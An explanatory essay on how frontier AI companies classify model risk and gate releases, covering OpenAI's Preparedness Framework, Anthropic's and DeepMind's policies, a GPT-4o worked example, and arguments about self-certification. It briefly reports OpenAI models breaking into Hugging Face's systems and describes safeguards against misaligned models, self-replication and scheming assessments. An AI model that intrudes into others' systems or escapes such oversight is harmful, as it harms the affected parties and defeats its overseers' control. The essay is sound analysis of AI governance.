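# Risk classifications that decide whether an AI model is released

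## How a test result becomes a release decision

A risk classification is a judgment that an AI model is at, above or below a defined level of danger in a named area, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. The companies that build the most capable models issue these judgments themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, grades its models against two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, have their own schemes. Each company publishes a safety framework, a policy that sets out its thresholds, tests, protective measures and decision-makers. These frameworks usually include a release gate, a rule that the company may release a model only if a stated condition is met.

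Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in the autumn of 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed that December. Under both policies, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must put certain protections in place before it goes any further with that model. A company can make this promise years before any model has the ability, and it doesn't have to pay for the protections until a model comes close.

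### From threat model to system card

Before any testing begins, analysts write a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause a disaster, what steps they would take, and at which steps the model would make a difference. Analysts can start from the disaster, such as a biological attack, and work back to the model's contribution, or start from something the model can do and ask how people might misuse it. Good threat modelling usually does both, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of company practice by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

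The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a described ability that triggers set safeguards or limits once a model has it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI worries that such a model would multiply the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

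OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A worrying ability that does not meet all five criteria can go on a separate research list, which has no such thresholds. OpenAI put a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help on that list because it judged that the threat model for that risk was not yet mature enough.

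The capability tests come next. Every model that falls under the framework goes through a set of automated evaluations, and for each one OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold. Slower and more expensive checks can follow, such as laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, or sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI's testers are supposed to bring out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation, by using the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Breaking into a test network shows that a model has that ability, but failing to do so doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt might have worked.

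At OpenAI, staff compile test scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. Scores alone do not settle the classification, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A company can also make a precautionary classification, which treats a model as above a threshold when tests cannot rule that out. Such uncertainty can precede a firm finding, as it did with OpenAI's Astra model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and *Path to Astra* confirmed that level in September.

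A model rated High needs safeguards, which are measures to reduce the harm it could cause. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, which act against their makers' intentions. To guard against malicious users, the company can train the model to refuse, monitor for misuse, or give access only to customers it trusts. It can limit a misaligned model's permissions, log every action and require human approval for some of them. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Staff are supposed to say how they will measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough.

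Residual risk is the risk that remains after all this. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a Safeguards Report and judges whether the measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It then recommends release, more testing, or different conditions of release, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. For a major release, the company publishes its results and reasoning, normally in a system card, which accompanies the model and reports its tests, classifications and safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property.

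Any of these steps can go wrong even if the others go well. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), which compares the companies' safety documents, lists several ways this can happen: the threat model may be incomplete, elicitation may be weak, safeguards may work only under test conditions, and a company may accept residual risk out of public view. A system card gives readers a compressed version of the whole process, which Samadi sees as the source of the danger of overclaiming.

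### Capability, risk and training compute

People use the word "threshold" for different things, which causes a lot of confusion. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold limits the combined likelihood and severity of harm, such as at most one event of a given size in a set number of years. Risk also depends on how the company releases the model, so the same model poses one level of risk when a short list of customers uses it through a monitored service and another when anyone can download the weights.

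Company frameworks apply a capability threshold first and a further criterion second. If a model crosses the capability threshold, the developer must assess it more closely, and the further criterion then determines whether the model can be released with its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some people call this criterion a "residual risk threshold", a name that suggests somewhat more precision than the companies' criteria have. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon requires that they "appropriately mitigate" it, but neither phrase includes a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the severity part of a risk threshold but not the likelihood. Likelihood is harder to specify for AI than for nuclear power because nuclear engineers can draw on long records of component failure, while AI developers, as the Forum acknowledges,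 have mostly qualitative estimates and expert opinion.

A developer also has to choose what to compare the risk with. It can measure against a fixed date, which gives a stable standard but puts a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals are careless. Or it can measure marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what is already available. The Forum warns that the marginal method can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it discloses the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

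A training-compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, not on the model's ability or the harm it could do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can calculate that figure before the model exists, which makes it convenient for lawmakers. But compute is only loosely linked to ability. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Companies' frameworks have used compute mainly to prompt testing. In 2023, OpenAI committed to rerunning its evaluations whenever effective compute, a measure that also accounts for improvements in algorithms, more than doubled.

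### What a classification adds to an assurance

A company might publish "we are confident this model is safe" or "this model is below High in cybersecurity" about the same model.

The assurance would be hard to prove false because it names no harm and no degree of safety. If criminals later use the model to rob a bank, the company can reply that it was confident at the time, and this may well be true. The classification is easier to disprove, because one solid demonstration would be enough. If an independent researcher got the model to carry out an attack from start to finish, without human help, on a reasonably hardened network, that would show that the model has an ability that belongs at High and that the company was wrong.

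A High classification would have required OpenAI to have strong security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use by its own staff. The model was classified below High, which did not trigger these requirements. An advisory group reviewed the evidence, and the chief executive or a designee accepted the result, so critics know whom to question about the decision.

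The classification is easier to check than the assurance, but that doesn't make it more comforting, because it claims less. It covers only severe harms in cybersecurity, so the model might still be dangerous in biology or cause lesser harms. Its terms are also open to dispute, since competent engineers may disagree about which networks are reasonably hardened.

### A worked example: GPT-4o in 2024

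OpenAI's first framework (OpenAI, 2023) had a simpler release rule than the current one. It rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and improve itself. In persuasion, a Low model could write something about as convincing as a low-quality article. A Medium model matched typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. A High model was as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country's mind, and a Critical model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds from Medium upwards were speculative.

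Each model was to receive two scores in each area, one before safeguards (OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" score) and one after. After safeguards, a model had to score Medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and High or below for OpenAI to develop it further. OpenAI therefore could not deploy a model that started at High in cybersecurity until safeguards lowered its score to Medium, though restricting access to trusted parties might count as such a safeguard. The highest score in any area became the model's overall score, so a low score in biology could not offset a high one in cybersecurity.

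OpenAI applied the scheme to GPT‑4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, and published the results in the *GPT‑4o System Card* in August 2024.

| Area | What the testers did | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Set 172 hacking-competition tasks, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of collegiate and 1% of professional | Low |
| Biological threats | Compared experts and novices working with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with a version trained not to refuse; also ran automated question sets | 69% on an automated set about practical know-how and troubleshooting | Low |
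| Persuasion | Compared its text with articles by professional writers, and its voice with human speakers | Text beat the human writers in 3 of 12 instances, but not overall | Borderline Medium |
| Model autonomy | Set tasks that a model would need in order to copy itself and acquire resources | 0% on end-to-end replication tasks over 100 trials | Low |

The risk level is easier to infer from some of these rows than from others. A model that fails every replication task in 100 trials is plainly not close to surviving on its own. But a reader can't tell from a score of 69% on laboratory troubleshooting that the level is Low. Someone had to compare that score and the other results with the definition of Medium, under which a model gives existing experts meaningfully better help in making a known threat.

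Persuasion was the close call. OpenAI had registered its cut-offs in advance, so it could not change them after seeing the data. The voice version stayed at Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people in American states without a competitive Senate race, the model's audio clips shifted opinion by 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations by 65% as much as human conversations. The text version barely crossed into Medium. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. The overall score was therefore Medium, and the model could be released under the rule.

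The group rated GPT-4o before safeguards were applied, so the model met the condition without them. The one difficult judgement, whether persuasion was Low or Medium, did not affect release because the rule permitted both. The case shows how the rule worked, but not whether OpenAI would have withheld a model that failed the condition if it badly wanted to sell it. Outside testers had no say in the first release. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research contributed assessments of the model's autonomy and capacity for scheming only after OpenAI had deployed a version with text output.

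When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it dropped the Low and Medium risk levels because they played no operational part, and it moved persuasion to its usage policies. It also replaced the ceiling on risk scores with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, which it still uses.

### Who decides

In May 2024, between the first framework and the GPT-4o card, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. According to Samadi's summary, each signatory promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, specify what it would do if a model approached or crossed them, maintain an accountability structure, and publish how it was doing all this. The commitments did not specify what any particular threshold would mean. More than a dozen companies later published frameworks, by the Frontier Model Forum's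 count in 2025, and those of the three companies discussed here give the final say to rather different people.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, including whether to accept residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can review them, and the board can reverse them. The group's independence is limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership may also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster", as the framework puts it.

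In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. The company wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" does not make review mandatory, so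 it is unclear whether every such decision reaches either body.

Anthropic relies more on a recurring Risk Report than on a verdict at launch. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose version 3.3 took effect in May 2026, the company writes a report every three to six months covering all its public models and some internal ones. Samadi, working from the detailed text of version 3.1, reports that internal experts draft it and that the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve it. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint Anthropic directors, must also approve. Since version 3.2, the Trust has also had a larger role in requesting outside reviews and approving the choice of reviewers.

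Google DeepMind's process, set out in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, is based on what it calls Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches an alert threshold, meaning it may be getting close to one of these levels, staff assess the risk and draw up a response. Once the model reaches the level itself, they add a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Before the company can release the model or put it to high-risk internal use, what Samadi calls "the appropriate governance function" must find the residual risk acceptable. That is much vaguer than requiring a chief executive's signature, and a critic of a Google classification would first have to find out who made the judgement.

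## The case that a stated classification deserves more weight than an assurance

If a company places its model below High in cybersecurity, someone could prove it wrong. Defenders of classification think the label also deserves some deference, mainly from the company's own executives and to a lesser degree from the public. METR made the original case for tying safeguards to dangerous abilities, the Frontier Model Forum has explained why companies fix thresholds early, and Samadi has studied what the resulting documents allow an outsider to do. Their arguments rest on five features that a bare assurance of safety doesn't need. The company fixed the condition in advance, attached a consequence to it, assigned the verdict to a particular body, left a record, and allowed other people to plan around the result.

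### METR's argument for responsible scaling policies

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023, then called ARC Evals, it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which explains a new kind of company policy it had been advising several parties on. Under such a policy, a developer states what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models, or making them more capable, until those protections improve.

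One of METR's examples concerns biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous one already, METR wrote, and a future model might supply that expertise by guiding a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. If the developer couldn't stop users from getting this help, it would have to keep the model from everyone, including its own employees. If it couldn't protect the weights from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and develop no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough. A developer that could prevent both misuse and theft could go on offering the model, which matters because METR expected these abilities to arrive together with very useful ones, such as help with medical research.

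METR hoped that this policy would appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who wants a moratorium expects the tests to find dangerous abilities soon, which would halt development under the policy. Someone who thinks it is too early to worry expects the tests to find nothing, so development would continue. Both can support the policy without settling their disagreement. METR added in brackets that this holds only if the evaluations are accurate enough.

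METR thought a good policy had to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. A company that published just a definition of High would have covered only the limits. Under accountability, METR wanted outsiders to be able to see whether the company was keeping its commitments, and it wanted the company not to change the policy hastily or out of public view.

METR also addressed the objection that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead. Its proposal would let a developer exceed its own limits if rivals posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried every other way to prevent it, including lobbying hard for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. A company that only offers assurances never has to make such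 an admission. Even so, METR expected voluntary commitments to be too weak to contain the risks, and offered them as a first step towards regulation.

### A condition fixed in advance

A company about to launch a model knows which classification it would like. Whoever defined High a year or two earlier didn't know which model the definition would catch or how a delay would affect the company. That is the simplest reason to give weight to a threshold that predates the model, and why it mattered that OpenAI registered its cut-offs for GPT-4o's persuasion tests before it saw the data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds, published in February 2025, says that without predefined thresholds, safety decisions may become more ad hoc and developers will find it harder to weigh risks against benefits. It adds that protections against biological or advanced cyber attacks can take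 a lot of money and time to build, so a company that waits for the finished model before deciding what it needs may be too late.

People can usefully fix only so much in advance. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Lawmakers can prohibit killing by a general rule because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and they can list most of those, such as self-defence, as exceptions. They can't do the same for careless driving. Nobody can foresee every situation that calls for care, or what each precaution would require people to give up, so lawmakers require "reasonable care" and leave the courts to work out what that means.

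In OpenAI's framework, the definition of High in cybersecurity is fairly close to a fixed rule. The requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is much more like a standard of reasonable care, because someone has to decide what it means for each model. Committing to the framework in advance therefore supports the classification more than the release decision that follows.

A commitment with exceptions for competitive pressure can still be a commitment, though critics may disagree. Hart answered a similar objection with the example of someone who promises to visit a friend but then has to stay with a person who is dangerously ill. Everyone accepts the excuse, and nobody concludes that promises don't bind. This argument only works while the exceptions stay narrow, however, and "unless a rival does it first" could become very wide in an industry with several rivals.

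### A consequence attached

*Responsible Capability Scaling* describes what Anthropic considered the most notable part of its 2023 policy, a commitment to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever their abilities outran the company's capacity to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic has since moved from that system of ascending levels towards recurring reports, but the early version shows most plainly how a finding about a model determines what the company must do next.

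Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, gave the best-known account of how a rule can bind someone who has good reasons to break it. In one example from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. The loser may still believe that his arguments were better, but he can't go back to acting on them, because he went to the arbitrator so that someone else would do the weighing. In a passage that Himma quotes in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Raz wrote that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". If the loser treated the decision as one more consideration to weigh against his original arguments, he would count those arguments twice.

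Suppose a company has a model that is good at breaking into networks, and a rival plans to launch a similar one next month. Before anyone has classified the model, the head of sales can reasonably argue for skipping some of the work on safeguards, because the company would earn more and customers would get a useful product sooner. A colleague can point to the danger of giving criminals a tool that automates attacks. The executives then have to weigh the two arguments.

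When the company wrote its framework, it knew that safeguards cost money and that delay helps rivals, and it still decided that a model with High capability needed safeguards. So once it classifies this model as High, lost revenue is no longer a reason to skip them, even if the head of sales is right about every figure.

Only some reasons are excluded in this way. Revenue still counts when the company chooses between two adequate safeguards, decides which customers to serve first, or abandons a product that would cost too much to protect. Reasons for extra caution also still count, because the framework sets a minimum. An executive worried about a danger the framework doesn't cover can still argue for holding the model back.

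An assurance does not require the company to decide in advance which risks profit cannot justify. A chief executive can be sincerely confident that a model is safe partly because launching it would be so profitable.

Under Raz's "normal justification thesis", which *Can Raz's Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) reproduces, a person normally has authority over someone who would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. AI companies already have excellent reasons not to help anyone kill thousands of people. Their executives might act on those reasons more reliably by following a framework than by deciding afresh at every launch, when customers are excited, staff are tired and a rival has made an announcement. That seems plausible for most launches, but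 less so when the framework is old, because the person who wrote a threshold in 2023 knew far less about these models than the person who applies it in 2026.

Many readers found Raz's account implausible, as he acknowledged in *The Problem of Authority*, where he modified parts of it. Travis Quigley objects that Raz's own premises don't support excluding reasons altogether. If the purpose of obeying the state is to get better results, Quigley argues, people are likely to do better with an automatic habit of obedience that they can break when necessary. The same could be true of a release gate. If hospitals urgently needed a model rated High to repair a flaw that criminals were already exploiting, a company that refused even to discuss an exception might do more harm than good. Defenders can concede this without weakening their case much, as long as commercial benefit can't justify an exception.

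None of this obliges the public to believe the classification. A framework directs the company's staff, but to an outsider the classification is closer to expert advice. Raz's test can still be applied to advice. A reader has reason to defer to the company if she would be right more often by accepting its judgement than by forming her own. Most people would be, if the company is honest, because they have no access to the company's tests of the model. A government laboratory that has run its own tests has much less reason to defer.

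### A verdict from an authorised body

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin sorted utterances by what a speaker does in making them. A jury that convicts a defendant gives what Austin called a "verdictive", a finding, based on evidence or reasons, about something that is hard to be certain of. A judge who passes sentence performs an "exercitive", the use of a power to decide what is to happen.

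When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds that a model has reached High, it gives a verdict, which can be false even if the group had every right to give it. Austin used the example of an umpire, whose ruling makes a batsman out but is still correct or incorrect on the evidence. When the leadership approves the release, it exercises a power, and critics can call its decision reckless but not false. Suppose an executive finds that a model is below High because she has already decided to release it. A critic with no view on whether the release was wise can still object that she let the decision determine the verdict.

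Austin also observed that giving a verdict commits a person to consistency and to whatever follows from the verdict. A court that finds for an injured person may commit itself to awarding damages. Similarly, a company that classifies one model as High in March will have trouble classifying an equally capable successor lower in June. An assurance commits the company to less. Austin thought that guaranteeing that something is the case worked like his "expositives", the expressions people use to make clear their place in an argument or conversation.

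A company can have the last word on whether a model is High without "High" meaning whatever the company wants it to mean. Hart used an example from sport to answer the parallel claim that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Players without an official scorer keep the score themselves and mostly agree. Once they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, their own opinions about the score no longer affect the result, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer is wrong. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", an imagined game in which no ruling could be a mistake because the only rule is that the scorer awards whatever he likes.

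An independent researcher who finds that a model belongs at High is like one of Hart's players. Her finding doesn't stop the release, but she is applying the same definition as the company, and she may be right. Defenders can therefore call the company's classification authoritative without calling it infallible, because it determines what the company does next even if it is wrong.

Hart's answer depends on the rule having a core of settled meaning. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that he never denied that judges have discretion, only that they have enough of it to turn law into scorer's discretion. Company frameworks also leave plenty to judgement, and that judgement would have to be limited in the same way. Hart also thought that a game could survive occasional bad rulings but not constant ones. If a company repeatedly classified models as below High when they plainly met the definition,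 the public would eventually learn nothing from its label except what the company had decided to release. The company also has a stake in how its models are classified, whereas a cricket scorer doesn't usually have a stake in the match.

### A record that outsiders can follow

Samadi argues that a test result has no public authority until a document states which decision it can support. For example, GPT-4o's score on laboratory troubleshooting becomes useful once a reader knows which threat the test represents, which threshold the company compared the score with, and who made the comparison.

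Samadi thinks a framework is valuable because it lets people name the steps behind a public claim. Suppose OpenAI releases a model classified as High and reports that its safeguards are sufficient. A critic can ask for the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the judgement about residual risk, and ask who approved the release. The company may refuse, but she still knows what to ask for, which she wouldn't if it had only said it took safety seriously. A journalist or legislator can ask the same questions a year later, after the people who approved the release have left.

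The record also covers changes to the rules. Anthropic keeps a public list of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, with links to earlier versions, and the May 2026 entry includes a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A reader can compare the wordings and ask whether the company changed the threshold because it had learned something about the threat or so that it could release its next model. Samadi warns that updating frameworks without public change logs would weaken the memory that accountability depends on.

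Samadi argues that some discretion is unavoidable when the evidence is this uncertain, so companies should at least record who exercised it and what evidence they had to consider. A good record doesn't show that the judgement was good. But the standard is sensible, and critics can apply it even if they can't run tests.

### Other people's reliance

People outside the company rely on its classifications when they make plans. A bank might consult one before connecting a model to its network, and a government might use one to decide how urgently to prepare for automated attacks. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, a 2023 forum post, said that one advantage of the new policies was that commitments made in advance would help outsiders predict what companies would do and help the companies coordinate with one another. METR also wanted a developer's adoption of such a policy to reliably indicate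 how the developer would behave.

When people rely on a label, it gains some force that the company doesn't control. Once customers and officials take High to mean that certain protections are in place, a company that quietly removed them would betray people who had acted on its word. That force grows if companies mean the same thing by their labels. In May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* described an emerging consensus among its member firms on a core biosafety threshold. A government that had prepared for one company's model above that threshold could reuse much of that preparation for another company's.

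Of the five sources of authority, reliance is the least connected to truth. People can rely on a mistaken label as heavily as on a correct one, and they may find the mistaken label harder to abandon once they have organised their business around it.

### Porter on rules and outside pressure

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that organisations that adopt fixed rules and numbers usually do so because outsiders distrust them, and that experts who have the public's confidence prefer to use their own judgement. When a British parliamentary committee investigated life insurance in 1853, leading actuaries resisted the idea that a standard formula could replace their skill and discretion in judging a company's soundness. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, had to defend its dams and flood defences against rival agencies, railways and electricity companies,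 so it developed increasingly standardised calculations of costs and benefits.

AI companies look more like the Corps than the actuaries. Their industry is young, many people distrust them, and in 2023 some of their critics wanted to halt the work. Porter's thesis suggests that such companies would publish thresholds and test scores, as they did, and that they would return to expert judgement where they could. OpenAI later replaced its ceiling on risk scores with a judgement about safeguards, which fits that pattern, although the company may have had better reasons for the change.

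A rule adopted under pressure can still make it harder for officials to favour their friends, or for executives to favour their own products. But an organisation that wants to protect itself from criticism needs a rule it can defend in public, and the easiest rule to defend may not be the one that measures danger best. Porter's thesis can explain why people accept a classification, but it gives no reason to think the classification is correct.

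### The test case of credit ratings

Financial markets had used published risk grades for more than a century before AI companies introduced theirs. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the highest grade. In the United States, ratings acquired all five sources of authority. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's published their scales in advance. Regulators attached consequences to the grades. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds with poor ratings, and in 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital brokers had to hold to ratings from agencies it recognised. The agencies left a public record of their grades, and investors relied on them widely.

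Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in "The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?" (1999) that regulation had become the main source of credit ratings' value. In his account, the agencies were selling "regulatory licenses". A good rating allowed a bank or a money-market fund to hold a bond that the rules would otherwise have barred. Borrowers would pay for that access even if the rating gave investors no information beyond what the bond's price already showed. An inaccurate rating could therefore have the same regulatory effect as an accurate one.

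The mortgage crisis supported his argument. In the years before 2008, banks bundled home loans, many of them to people with poor credit, into securities, and the agencies rated a large share of these securities AAA. House prices then fell across the country, which the agencies had modeled as very unlikely. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

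By September 2008, investors had strong reasons to doubt the credit rating agencies' judgement, but financial contracts still depended on their ratings. On 15 September, the three largest agencies downgraded the insurer AIG. Its contracts required it to hand over billions of dollars in collateral if its rating fell, and it didn't have the money. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

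Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to remove references to credit ratings from its regulations and substitute its own standard of creditworthiness. National banks now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to repay. Ratings remained in use because private contracts and the rules of many investment funds still refer to them. Partnoy complained in 2017 that the markets still depended on them too heavily.

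A classification can have every source of authority that its defenders describe and still be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX held a valid safety certificate when it crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. This applies most directly to favourable classifications. A "Below High" rating does for an AI model roughly what an AAA rating did for a bond. It lets the product reach the market on easier terms, so everyone with a stake in selling the product wants that rating.

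### The defenders' reply

Defenders of classification can accept that authority doesn't guarantee accuracy. METR more or less did so at the start, when it described the science of testing for catastrophic risks as very new and admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs of danger without constantly raising false alarms. It always argued for classification by comparing it with companies releasing models on their own confidence, and a flawed test whose result has consequences may well be better than that.

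They can also point out that a company can choose which way to err. A rating agency had little to gain from giving a bond a lower grade than the evidence required. An AI company can make precautionary classification its rule, and then it will more often lose time and money through its mistakes than expose the public to an attack. Some models will be labeled more dangerous than they are, but most of the public would prefer that kind of inaccuracy.

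Their best argument is that people could measure how bad the mortgage ratings were because the grades were on record. The Commission could calculate its figure of 83% because Moody's had graded every security. If the banks had only assured their customers that these were sound investments, there would still have been losses and lawsuits, but no one could have calculated a failure rate. In Dodd-Frank, Congress kept ratings but took away much of their automatic legal force, and it required the agencies to publish statistics on how their past ratings had performed.

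AI companies can't yet offer statistics like these. Each has classified only a few models, and the disasters the classifications concern are too rare to produce useful statistics. To show that the classifications deserve their authority, defenders would have to look for mistakes before a disaster happens. They could ask outside testers to re-examine models that a company had placed below High, and publish how often the testers disagreed.

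## The case that companies are certifying themselves

When OpenAI classifies one of its models below High, it has built the model, defined the danger, run the tests and judged the results, and it then sells the model. Even the agencies that rated mortgage bonds were separate companies from the banks that sold them. Critics call OpenAI's arrangement self-certification. They argue that the company profits from a low classification, words its thresholds loosely enough to fit several verdicts, lets its executives reject the advice of the people who reviewed the evidence, and can change the rules when they become inconvenient. Their main evidence is OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

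### The seller grades the product

A higher classification means OpenAI has to meet more requirements. A model classified as High needs safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough.

OpenAI has given some idea of what it loses through tighter controls and pauses. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Astra showed early signs of reaching Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its controls, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The security work had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, the chief executive, Sam Altman,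 and the president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that a further pause in September had hurt the company competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

Costs like these can affect a verdict even if nobody lies. Testers can always try one more prompt or tool, so someone has to decide when to stop. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may accept test scores below the preset levels without further action, and may ask for deeper study of scores above them. If staff are slightly more inclined to re-examine bad news than good news, they will make more mistakes in favour of release.

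Outsiders can't easily tell how well the testers are protected from this pressure. In August 2026 they couldn't even find out whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team, because the company and the Financial Times gave the conflicting accounts that Constantin describes.

Defenders reply that the company knows its model best and would suffer if it misjudged the risk. The second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and most of the damage from a disaster on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers would fall on other people.

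The better reply to this argument is that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the most burdensome classification available, which a company that always chose the least burdensome one would not have done. This is weaker evidence about close cases, because Astra may not have been one. By OpenAI's account, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A bias towards release would show up in the models that the company had placed just below a threshold.

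### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI published the new framework with a list of twelve key changes. The list does not include the most troubling changes, and some of those it does include are easier to defend than critics acknowledge.

OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels on the grounds that they played no operational part. It was right that the line between them had never decided a release, since it could release a model that scored either. But the public lost an early warning. GPT-4o's borderline Medium score for persuasion showed readers that models were moving up the scale. Under the new scheme, GPT-4o and a much weaker model would both be classed as below High.

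In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It explained that persuasion's risks didn't meet the definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle them through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. The ban restricts customers, however, and the framework no longer has a persuasion threshold that could stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

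The exclusion follows from the definition of severe harm, but OpenAI also wrote that definition. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects more generally that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A danger that nobody can yet measure can't have a threshold, however bad it is. In May 2026, OpenAI brought back part of the excluded subject by including "harmful manipulation" in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

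The change that drew the most attention was to the rule on releasing High models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The report is accurate but makes the change look larger than it was, because the old rule also let OpenAI release a model that started at High once safeguards had lowered its score.

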